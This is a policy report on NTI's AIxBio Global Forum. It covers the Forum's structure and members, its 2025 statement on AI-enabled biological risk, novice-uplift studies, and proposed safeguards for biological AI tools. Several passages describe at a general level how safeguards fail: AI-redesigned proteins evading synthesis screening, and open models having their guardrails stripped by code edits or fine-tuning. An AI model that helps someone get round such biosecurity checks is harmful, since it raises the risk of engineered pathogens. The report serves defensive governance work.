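# NTI's AIxBio Global Forum on governing AI-enabled biological risks

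## How the Forum began, who belongs to it and how it is run

The AIxBio Global Forum is an international expert group that works to reduce the risk that people will misuse artificial intelligence to engineer dangerous biological agents. "AIxBio" means the convergence of AI and the life sciences, and "AIxBio capabilities" are AI capabilities that enable the engineering of living systems. The Forum's members are individuals from AI companies, biosecurity organisations, universities and research funders. They can publish advice and build tools, but they have no power to impose binding rules. The Forum is convened by the global biological policy team (NTI | bio) of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation in Washington that works on nuclear and biological threats.

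### What the AI models do, and where a design becomes physical

*The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), the NTI report from which the Forum grew, treated two sorts of AI model as separate problems. The first is the large language model (LLM), a general-purpose model trained mainly on text, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents. LLMs are not built specifically for biology, but they have absorbed a great deal of published science and can explain it to beginners. The worry is that more people might therefore be able to attempt something harmful. In 2023 some experts doubted that LLMs added much to an ordinary search engine, because the models stated falsehoods convincingly and could pass on little of the hands-on skill that laboratory work demands. LLMs have improved greatly since then, so these doubts carry less weight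 today.

A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to give predictions, insights or designs. (Carter and colleagues used "biodesign tool" for much the same thing.) Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the three-dimensional structure of about 90% of the proteins in a 2020 test. Other tools work in reverse, proposing a sequence for a protein with properties the user has chosen. The users are mostly specialists, who still have to test each design in the laboratory. The worry with these tools is how bad the worst outcome could be, since they might one day yield toxins or pathogens more harmful than anything that evolves naturally. Carter and colleagues were unsure if or when AI could design anything as complex as a pathogen. By August 2026, scientists had already used AI to design and make a virus not found in nature, according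 to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*.

A design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, which usually starts with ordering DNA. Synthesis screening is therefore important. Manufacturers of DNA and RNA compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening works whichever model produced the design, and whether or not the model's developer took precautions. Many of the experts Carter and colleagues interviewed wanted to strengthen screening.

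Screening has gaps, however. In 2023 no country required manufacturers to screen. *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, one of NTI's periodic reviews of the field, reported the first serious bipartisan bill in the United States to make screening mandatory (Teran, 2026). Screening software has also relied on similarity to known sequences, so it can miss a harmful protein that AI has redesigned to do the same job with a different sequence, as researchers have shown. Jake Jordan, the head of NTI | bio, wrote for NTI in September 2026 that a joint effort to patch the software raised detection of such variants to 72% on average, and to 97% for those most likely to still work.

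### NTI's earlier projects and the 2023 proposal

The Forum follows a way of working that NTI adopted in 2018. On 29 October that year, NTI launched the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative (BIRRI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, because it believed biotechnology was advancing faster than governments could oversee it. Participants, including the World Health Organization and the Wellcome Trust, took up five proposals, and NTI formed working groups on them in 2019.

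Two of the five proposals clearly led to later projects. The proposal for a "universal platform to prevent illicit gene synthesis" led to the Common Mechanism, software that DNA manufacturers can use to screen orders and customers at low cost. On 15 February 2024, NTI released the software and launched the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation based in Geneva, to distribute it (NTI, 2024). The other proposal concerned standards for research funders. NTI and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which finances vaccine development, launched the Bio Funders Compact on 20 June 2024, according to CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024). Funders who sign it promise to review the biosafety and biosecurity of research before they fund it, and to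 check on the work afterwards. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* page lists three signatories: CEPI, the philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund.

The 2023 report came out of the same initiative and drew on interviews with more than 30 experts. Its preliminary findings were tested at an online workshop that August, and the finished report was presented in London alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. The first of its six recommendations was to establish an international "AI-Bio Forum", where AI developers and biosecurity specialists would identify new risks and develop guardrails, meaning measures applied to an AI model itself, from development to release, to make misuse less likely. The report did not seek a consensus among the interviewees, so the recommendations were its own. The interviewees disagreed about international institutions.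 A few wanted a formal body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while others thought AI was changing too quickly, and touched too many sectors, for central oversight. Both groups could accept a forum without formal powers, though this postponed the question of enforcement.

An outside endorsement soon followed in the Global Health Security Agenda's *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). The Agenda is a partnership of nearly 70 countries, together with international and private organisations, and APP3 is its group on biosafety and biosecurity. The group called for urgent action on all six of NTI's recommendations, in nearly NTI's own words. This showed goodwill from a well-connected body but did not commit the member governments, and the group added no reasons of its own for choosing a new forum.

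### The meetings of 2024

On 11 January 2024 NTI gathered specialists in synthetic biology, machine learning, bioinformatics and security policy to work out the scope of the new body. The body first met formally online on 10 and 11 April, as the International AI-Bio Forum. NTI counted more than 25 participants, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, and people from multilateral institutions. They discussed the Forum's scope, structure and first priorities, and wanted countries without advanced AI to take part in its work. One participant said that "the risks will come for free" to such countries, but that they would have to invest before they saw any benefit from AI.

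The next session was part of BIRRI's annual meeting in Cambridge, England, in early June. NTI presented two documents to more than 25 experts. One was a discussion paper to help develop a research agenda on safeguarding LLMs, biological AI tools and automated science (in which AI carries out steps in research, from forming hypotheses to running robotic experiments). The other was a white paper on how to structure and run the Forum. Participants also suggested pilot projects for safeguarding biological AI tools.

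By the autumn the Forum had its present name and two technical working groups. Teran, an NTI consultant, described the groups' first meetings, which drew more than 50 experts in total. On 25 September the group on guardrails for biological AI tools discussed how to screen the tools' inputs and outputs, and how to record data that would help a DNA manufacturer judge a design's purpose. On 17 October the group on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations asked for standard ways of testing what AI models can do, with third parties running some of the tests. NTI scheduled a meeting of the full Forum for December 2024.

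### Choosing a structure

NTI's white paper *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* gives the fullest account of what NTI intended the Forum to be. It compares seven existing organisations and notes where each falls short as a model.

| Organisation | What it is | Shortcoming, in NTI's view |
|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | Expert group with a secretariat inside the OECD | Develops no standards or tools and does not put its recommendations into operation |
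| Partnership on AI | Independent non-profit with companies and non-profits as members | No standards or tools yet, and no governments |
| CEPI | Foundation that finances research with public and private money | Shapes markets but develops no standards or tools |
| World Institute for Nuclear Security | Independent membership body for people who work with nuclear materials | Neither sets standards nor supports research |
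| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | United Nations agency | Standards take about two years or more |
| IBBIS | Independent foundation that works with industry and governments | Reach may be limited without official ties to the UN |
| World Economic Forum | Global non-profit that promotes public-private cooperation | Sets no standards and develops no tools |

Only two of the seven, ICAO and IBBIS, develop practical tools or standards, which is the work NTI had in mind. ICAO has authority but is slow, while IBBIS can move quickly but has no official standing. The white paper's recommendations are mostly meant to combine some of ICAO's authority with some of IBBIS's speed.

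For the short term, NTI chose IBBIS and the World Economic Forum as models. It took the idea of a technical consortium from IBBIS, in which specialists each contribute to a defined project. It also adopted IBBIS's independent non-profit status, open finances, and a board and advisory group meant to balance regional representation against speed. Like the World Economic Forum, it would give both industry and governments a place in the governing structure, so that each would trust the advice. NTI had launched IBBIS only four months before the Cambridge meeting, so it had an interest in choosing that model, but it also knew better than anyone how the model worked.

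The white paper left three long-term options open. One was for the Forum to become part of a UN agency or another standard-setting body, modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). All 193 countries that have signed ICAO's founding convention may attend its assembly. Between assemblies, decisions are made by a smaller elected council, which includes seats for the states most important to air transport. NTI liked that arrangement because AI development is also concentrated in a few countries. But ICAO takes two years to set a standard, which is probably too slow for AI, and deciding who should represent the AI industry is harder than deciding who should represent the airlines. NTI also thought countries were unlikely to agree on a new UN body for AI in the current geopolitical climate.

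Alternatively, the Forum could stay independent, which would keep it quick and focused on biology but give it less influence over global norms. NTI said the Forum would then have to show that it could develop measures that reduce risk and that key people were adopting them. The remaining option was to join an existing AI initiative such as the Partnership on AI, which already brings companies and civil society together. But the Partnership had no explicit focus on biosecurity, and without UN status it might lack credibility with many governments.

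NTI leaned towards keeping the Forum independent, at least for the foreseeable future, with a "coalition of the willing" among states gathering around it over time. This seems the realistic choice, but it makes the Forum's standing with governments depend entirely on how useful its work is, whereas a UN agency keeps its standing even in years when it produces little.

Under any of these structures, the Forum's members would need to be open with one another to build shared norms, but a detailed discussion of hazards, or of how a safeguard works, could help someone with bad intentions. AI companies may also regard their safeguards as trade secrets. The white paper left the rules for handling such information to the Forum's first meetings.

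NTI described itself as "taking the first steps" and wanted the Forum to operate as an independent entity, with its own staff, within two to three years. Counting from June 2024, that means between mid-2026 and mid-2027. This had not happened by September 2026, when Jordan still described the working groups as a way for NTI to bring people together and NTI listed the Forum among its own projects. The delay has a precedent at NTI, where more than five years passed between the launch of BIRRI and that of IBBIS. For now, NTI chooses the Forum's staff and hosts its publications, and the safeguards against undue influence envisaged in the white paper depend on NTI's good faith.

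### Objectives, working groups and members

NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page lists three objectives: a shared understanding of the biosecurity risks associated with AI, tools and practices that guard against those risks while protecting beneficial uses, and the adoption of national and global governance. The working groups do the technical work and pass the results to the full Forum for discussion. In the summer of 2026, NTI added a third group to the two from 2024. The new group works on how to evaluate the biological capabilities of AI systems.

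Some documents from this process are not Forum documents. The 2025 statement on biosecurity risks came from experts working in the context of the Forum. The framework for managed access to biological AI tools and the horizon scans appeared under the names of NTI or individual authors, and some members may not endorse them.

NTI says the Forum has more than 25 members and, as of August 2026, had named the 19 who wanted their participation made public. Their geographical spread is unusual for a body concerned with AI. At least ten of the 19 work at institutions outside Europe and North America: three in Nigeria, two each in India and China, and one each in Argentina, Jordan and Singapore. The white paper had criticised the fact that a handful of mostly Western countries were leading the governance of AI, and NTI has acted on that criticism in its choice of members.

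The mix of sectors is more lopsided, with biosecurity and health security specialists predominating. Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind is the only person on the list from a frontier AI laboratory, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience is the only one from a DNA manufacturer. Anthropic took part in April 2024 but has no one on the list. No ministry or regulator is represented either, although NTI describes the Forum as including policymakers. The closest to a government body is Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, where Nicole Wheeler works. The list also has few, if any, academic developers of biological AI tools, although Carter and colleagues had judged many of their tools to be as good as industry's or better. Some of these groups may take part without being listed, because companies and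 officials have more reason than academics to keep their names off a public list. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the AI industry would feel bound by the Forum's recommendations.

Nine of the 19 members also had ties to NTI already. Wheeler co-wrote the 2023 report, and Diggans, Sella Nevo of the research organisation RAND and Ryan Ritterson all took part in the project behind it. Piers Millett directs IBBIS, which Suryesh Namdeo of the Indian Institute of Science and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University advise. Andrew Hebbeler of CEPI and Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio belong to organisations that signed the Bio Funders Compact. Such ties help a new group start work quickly, but they also make the Forum's agreement with NTI's positions weaker evidence of wide support than the spread of countries might suggest.

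### Who pays

NTI's page for the Forum names no funder, and the white paper mentioned only philanthropies and governments as possible sources. The documents do show who has paid for related work. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave NTI's biosecurity programme $6 million over three years, and it also funded the launch of BIRRI. Jaime Yassif, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for biosecurity at the time of the grant, later led NTI | bio and co-wrote the 2023 report. Fidelity Charitable supported that report, but it manages giving accounts for other donors, so its name reveals little about where the money came from.

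The most recent funding comes from OpenAI, an AI developer. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on 17 August, announced grants to 14 projects, which share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using the company's models. NTI | bio will use its grant to examine whether organisations in different countries can lawfully and securely share information about AI capabilities, biological risks and ways to reduce them, and then to design a basic system for doing so. The project lasts six months, and results are due in 2027. OpenAI did not mention the Forum, and Scientific American could not establish how much of the money NTI would receive. But the project's subject is close to the Forum's, and OpenAI makes the kind of model whose risks the Forum exists to assess.

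## The 2025 statement on AI and biological risk, and NTI's recommendations

The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), published in July, explains in fewer than a thousand words why 40 experts thought AIxBio capabilities needed safeguards. It bears the Forum's name, but the experts signed it as individuals, and more than half of them are not on the Forum's public list of members.

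### Four premises and a general conclusion

The signatories argued that AI is likely to lower the barriers for people who want to cause harm with biology, because it can supply knowledge and help with troubleshooting. They also thought AI could increase the maximum harm by making it possible to design pathogens more virulent or transmissible than any in nature. They were unsure about the timing, but thought this could be feasible "within the next few years" if nobody developed sufficient guardrails.

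The third premise concerned AI agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks on their own. Agents built for scientific work might pursue a goal in unexpected ways and create a hazard by accident, or someone malicious might use them. The last premise was that AI could weaken biodefence. It might help a dangerous biological agent evade disease surveillance, resist medical treatment or get past synthesis screening. If defences look weak, biological weapons may also seem more useful to those considering them.

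The signatories wrote that AI is "likely" to lower barriers, but only that it "could" raise the ceiling of harm or weaken defences. Yet the scenario they singled out as especially damaging depends on AI raising that ceiling. In it, a sophisticated actor uses biological AI tools to design, produce and release something much worse than a natural pathogen, with effects like those of COVID-19 or far greater. An experiment on whether chatbots help beginners tests the premise that AI lowers barriers, in which the signatories were most confident, but provides little evidence about this scenario.

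The signatories concluded that governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society should work together on governance mechanisms, technical guardrails and "other approaches". They named no specific measure, set no deadline and gave nobody a particular task. They also did not quantify any of the risks or discuss how guardrails might hinder legitimate research. People who want governments to license powerful biological models and people who want only voluntary standards could both sign the statement. That must have made signatures easier to collect, but it gives even a government that fully agrees no guidance on what to do next.

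### Do LLMs lower the barriers?

When the statement appeared, hardly anyone had run laboratory tests of the claim about barriers. In the spring 2026 horizon scan, Teran cited three uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without access to AI. Two took place in a laboratory and the other on computers, which explains why their results seem contradictory.

The largest bench study came from Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, cited the Forum's statement as one expression of the concern they wanted to test. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind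 and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the filters that normally block dangerous requests were off. The other half had only the internet. Everyone worked without a teacher on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. (The virus was a harmless one that gene therapists use.)

Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with LLMs and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

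The smaller results, though, lean toward the LLM group. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but even that gap could be due to chance. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the LLM group reached the step. Pooling all the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that LLMs made success less likely, to 2.6. In the other bench study on Teran's list, a pilot, the people with an LLM also completed more of the work, but ten participants are too few for a firm conclusion.

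The effect was large for tasks done on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to LLMs raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues described this as "4.16× more accurate", and a September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the figure, but it is a ratio of odds.

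Experts had attempted four of the eight task sets without AI, and the novices with LLMs beat them on three. On a test of practical virology, for instance, novices with LLMs scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices with only the internet 5.1%. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison somewhat overstates the novices' advantage. The LLMs alone often did better than the novices using them.

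The one exception was a long virology design task, on which the two groups scored about the same. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper on the method, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having an LLM, since LLMs are especially useful for finding such a paper. Some of the uplift on other tasks may also come from saving beginners a search that a more capable person could manage anyway.

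### The argument over hands-on skill

Sceptics can make a good case from the Active Site trial. Biologists have long held that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. Participants with strong LLMs, without the usual filters, had a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks, but they finished no more often than those with a search engine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. By the eighth week, the group with LLMs thought them less useful than they had in the second. The trial also left out setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, which anyone acting alone would have to do.

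The best reply is a second analysis of the same data, reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio examined the participants' conversations and notebooks, concentrating on a task in which people had to choose the right materials and method on a computer before doing anything by hand. Of the 60 people with LLMs who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them then succeeded, so hands-on skill looked like the obstacle. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could work, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

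So bad advice from the models explains part of the failure. The 41% probably overstates hands-on ability, because the people who got through the computer step may have been more capable than the rest, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done with a correct plan. More importantly, they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. This matters because better models would lower a barrier caused by wrong advice but leave one caused by a lack of manual skill roughly unchanged.

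Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, went further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argued that people can learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks, and that only expert judgement, which takes years, is a serious barrier. They cited the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the high-school students who compete in genetic engineering contests. Most of those students had teachers, so they are weak evidence of what somebody could learn alone. The Active Site trial is better evidence for the argument. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it.

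LLMs have clearly made biological knowledge easier to find and use. The models of mid-2025 gave beginners little help in the lab, but there are good reasons to expect more from later ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. The Active Site data make an effect above 2.6 unlikely for the 2025 models, so by the forecasters' estimate those models would have less than doubled that likelihood.

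Beginners may be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. The signatories' own worst scenario also involves a sophisticated actor. The September 2026 review suggests that experts in the relevant field gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic reached compatible conclusions about the models they released in April 2026. According to Teran, both judged that their models meaningfully helped users with some technical background, but did not match an expert's help in developing a new catastrophic weapon.

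### Does AI raise the ceiling?

The closest thing to a test of the ceiling came two months after the statement. The Arc Institute in California built Evo, an AI model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers adapted it to a virus that infects bacteria and had it generate new versions of the whole genome. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* reports that 16 of the 302 designs were viable. The signatories had listed viral genomes among the things that "future AI models" might design, and Evo had now designed them for one very simple kind of virus. The study appeared in *Science* in the summer of 2026, and news coverage such as IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* (2026) presented it as a turning point.

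The pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026), who has some academic background in such viruses, disputes in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* that the viruses were new in any interesting sense. eukaryote compares the work to training a language model on 15,000 poems, 134 of them copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then giving it the poem's opening line. If the model produced a recognisable *Ancient Mariner*, that would not show it can write poetry. In eukaryote's view, the researchers steered Evo so firmly towards a known virus that the result provides little evidence about whether Evo could design an unknown one.

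This objection is strong against the headlines but weaker against the statement. The signatories were worried about agents with novel properties, which a variant of a familiar pathogen could have. The Evo work doesn't show whether anyone can choose those properties. Making a viable virus is much easier than making one that is more virulent or more transmissible in people, and a virus that infects bacteria provides no evidence about either trait. Doubts about the evidence need not lead to doubts about the policy, since Eukaryote would like this line of research to stop while it is still unimpressive.

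There are more general reasons for caution. Biological AI models learn from data on well-studied organisms and common proteins, and Teran noted that data are scarcest for the rare cases that matter most for both breakthroughs and misuse. In one comparison, specialised tools predicted the effects of viral mutations better than large general models, including Evo's successor, although the general models had not been fine-tuned on viral sequences. Some of the experts Teran interviewed in late 2025 found models like Evo revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming.

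The ceiling could also rise without any great advance in the models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that experts can use AI agents to test and refine far more designs than before. That would make up for a low success rate, at least until the designs have to be tested in a laboratory. The premise is still a forecast. The Evo result supports its direction but gives little evidence about its timing, and the signatories' "next few years" are not over yet.

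### Agents and biodefence

Agents have become more capable since July 2025, but mostly within fixed limits. In a collaboration with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and carried out 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. Experts told Teran that such laboratories can automate particular workflows but cannot yet handle the range of tasks a human researcher does. An agent confined to one workflow has little opportunity to begin hazardous work by accident. The signatories' worry about unexpected research directions will deserve more weight once agents can choose their own methods and equipment.

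The evidence on biodefence is good for synthesis screening but limited elsewhere. Redesigned proteins were already a known problem for screening, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that LLM agents have outperformed the median human expert on tests that included evading it. The signatories gave no examples for disease surveillance or medical treatments, and their claims about both are plausible conjectures.

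### Who signed

NTI counted "more than 35" experts behind the statement in its announcement, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. By July 2026, NTI's web version, *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, listed 43. They include Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI; the Harvard geneticist George Church; Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand; and the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was one of three people who joined after the July 2025 version.

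The list of signatories is good evidence that the concern extends beyond biosecurity specialists and beyond the West. Church and Sang Yup Lee, of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, engineer organisms, and their work could suffer if governments restrict the tools. Four signatories work at Chinese organisations, at a time when rivalry between China and the United States makes official cooperation on biosecurity difficult. Others work in Nigeria, India and Singapore.

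The list of signatories is much weaker evidence about institutions. A note under the names states that affiliations are for identification only and do not imply endorsement. Anjali Gopal of Anthropic is the only signatory from a frontier AI laboratory, and her signature does not commit the company. Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, who is a member of the Forum, did not sign, and no signatory listed an affiliation with OpenAI or the Arc Institute. Two of the 43 signatories are NTI staff. NTI also invited anyone interested to sign, so the list does not show what share of the field agrees.

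### What NTI recommended in its own name

The signatories left the specifics to others. NTI offered some in its announcement, as three recommendations that the signatories did not sign. First, NTI wanted governments and private funders to pay for the development of guardrails for biological AI tools and other emerging capabilities, following a comprehensive research agenda. Second, it wanted life science funders to reward responsible development by considering biosafety and biosecurity when they award money, and to work with the Bio Funders Compact. Third, it wanted governments to spread good practices, as they emerged, through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives.

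Putting research before regulation is sensible, since a government can hardly require a safeguard that nobody has built. But the research has no end date, and the signatories thought the danger might be a few years away.

Funders can act without new laws, and they have influence over the university laboratories that build many biological AI tools. But they have no such influence over companies that spend their own money. By the spring of 2026, Teran was reporting that cuts to American research funding had begun to take effect, that large AI companies were investing heavily in biology, and that this could shift innovation from universities to industry. Such a shift would leave funders with less influence over how the tools are built.

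NTI's recommendations also fit some of the statement's premises better than others. They concentrate on biological AI tools, which mainly affect the ceiling, and do not mention general-purpose LLMs by name, although the best evidence that AI lowers barriers concerns LLMs. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90% of the LLM users gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. The three recommendations also omit synthesis screening, which the signatories had named as a defence that AI could undermine. This may be because NTI was already working on screening through IBBIS.

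NTI took the statement to governments in August 2025, when the working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention met in Geneva. NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) advertised a 90-minute lunchtime event at the Palais des Nations on how the convention's member states, industry and civil society could deal with AI-enabled biological risks. The speakers, who had all signed the statement, were Ayodotun Bobadoye of the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Nikki Teran, and Brian Tse of the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The event let them address diplomats but was not a formal part of the negotiations.

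## Safeguards for biological AI tools: managed access and built-in guardrails

NTI already had a list of possible guardrails when it called on governments and funders to pay for them. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) compiled the list in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* from interviews with more than 20 people and two meetings in mid-2024. Some of the guardrails are built into a tool, and others are forms of managed access, which lets only validated users reach a tool that contributes to biosecurity risk. Carter and colleagues hypothesized that built-in guardrails will not last without managed access. If a developer publishes a whole model, a user may be able to remove its screening by deleting a few lines of code, or retrain it to undo restrictions it has learned.

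Biological AI models currently have few safeguards to remove. AI companies test their LLMs for dangerous biological abilities and have policies on how people may use them, but Yassif, Teran and Palmer wrote in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, without giving a count, that biological AI models had "almost no equivalent safeguards".

NTI now presents several of the resulting proposals as part of the Forum's working groups' activity, although none of them is a Forum document.

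### What developers can build into a tool

The simplest safeguard would be to leave dangerous material, such as pathogen genomes, out of a model's training data, which might make the model bad at designing pathogens. Many of the experts Carter and colleagues consulted doubted this would work. Biological models are useful because they can handle cases outside their training data, so a model might still work for an excluded pathogen, especially if the pathogen's proteins resemble harmless ones. Removing data could also make the model worse at other tasks.

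The best evidence for these doubts came from OpenFold, an open-source version of AlphaFold 2. Its developers withheld broad groups of protein shapes from the training data, but this had only a limited effect on how well the model predicted them. The Arc Institute and its partners had similarly left viruses that infect humans, animals, plants or fungi out of the training data for Evo. Nobody had tested whether this made Evo worse at tasks involving those viruses, but somebody soon fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of data) on a human-infecting virus used in gene therapy. Even if withholding data works at first, its effect may not last once outsiders can retrain the model.

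Carter and colleagues still proposed a proper test of curation, because there was enough uncertainty to make one worthwhile. They warned that the results might draw attention to ways of misusing tools that look harmless. At least one interviewee wanted such work done only in private or classified settings.

A developer can also train a model to avoid certain outputs. In adversarial training, the model learns to produce good designs for harmless requests and nothing, or nonsense, for risky ones. In selective prediction, a separate part of the model determines whether the model should answer. Both methods are more direct than removing data, but someone first has to list what the model should avoid. No such list exists, experts disagree about what belongs on it, and a good one could help someone who wanted to cause harm.

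Screening a tool's outputs raises the same difficulty. Software would compare each design with known hazards and refuse it or flag it for review, much as DNA manufacturers do with orders. But similarity to known sequences is a weak test. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI-redesigned proteins could escape the manufacturers' screening software, and some still escape the repaired version.

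*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore recommends screening for hazardous function as well as similarity. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) objects that nobody can yet do this reliably. Whether a protein is harmful depends on its shape, what it binds to and how the immune system reacts, and a computer can't infer most of this from the sequence. Carter and colleagues saw the same problem and suggested the more modest step of screening for families of sequences that perform the same harmful function.

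NTI's prototype avoids part of the problem by checking the user's input rather than the new design. It works with tools that design binders, which are proteins that attach to another protein. The user has to specify the target protein, which may be familiar even when the design is entirely new. The prototype uses a protein language model to turn the target into numbers that reflect what the protein does, then checks them against a database of targets that could be dangerous to interfere with.

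Yassif and colleagues describe the prototype as a very early version. It covers only one kind of tool, the database needs more work, and their article gives no figures for how often the method misses a dangerous target or blocks a harmless one. They expect it to be more useful when combined with checks on users. That seems right, because anyone running an open design tool on their own computer could remove the screen.

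### A record that travels with the design

The experts were more enthusiastic about metadata, or information about how a design was created. When a DNA manufacturer receives an order for a sequence unlike anything in nature, it must either start a slow and costly inquiry with the customer or fill the order without knowing the full context, as NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture* explains.

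NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025), written with the software company Lattice Automation, sets out a standard record of how a design was made. While the user works, the design tool logs each operation, who performed it, when, and what it changed. When the user exports the design, the tool adds a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. It then encrypts or signs the record so that the user cannot edit it unnoticed.

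If the manufacturer has doubts about an order, the customer sends the record. The manufacturer recalculates the design's checksum and rejects the record if the result differs from the recorded checksum. If they match, the manufacturer can reconstruct earlier versions of the design and look for suspicious changes. The record is a separate file and need not contain the sequence itself. This helps customers protect trade secrets and lets design tools keep sending designs in the usual way.

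The standard still has technical problems. If one tool writes a sequence in capitals and another in lower case, the checksums will not match. Tools and manufacturers also have to agree on an encryption method and share keys. The approach assumes that nobody has tampered with the software that makes the record. The record is also optional, so a manufacturer can't conclude much from its absence until most honest customers send one.

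NTI and Lattice Automation planned to judge the standard by 11 criteria, including an exercise in which a team tries to defeat it. They hoped to get help from partners including the manufacturers' screening consortium and the protein design company Cradle. In September 2026, NTI was still calling the standard a prototype.

### The managed access framework

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out who should have access to which tools. Carter and Butchello began with six case studies of organisations that had restricted, or considered restricting, access to data or tools. They then interviewed 15 more people and presented a full draft at an online workshop on 24 September 2025.

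They start with what a developer gives away by releasing each part of a model. The code contains the architecture and algorithms. Other scientists can use it to judge the method, but it makes no useful predictions until somebody trains it. If the training data is also released, a competent user with enough computing power can build a model that performs equally well, so releasing both limits access only if training is too expensive for most people. The code and weights together are the finished model. Anyone who has them can run it, fine-tune it, pass it on and remove its guardrails, and the developer can never take it back.

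With an API, the model stays on its host's computers, so the host can keep the guardrails in place, watch for unusual patterns of use and refuse suspicious requests. Carter and Butchello would therefore ask less of people who use a model through an API than of people who want the whole model.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
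| 2 (low) | General model trained on many kinds of protein or genome sequence, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access |

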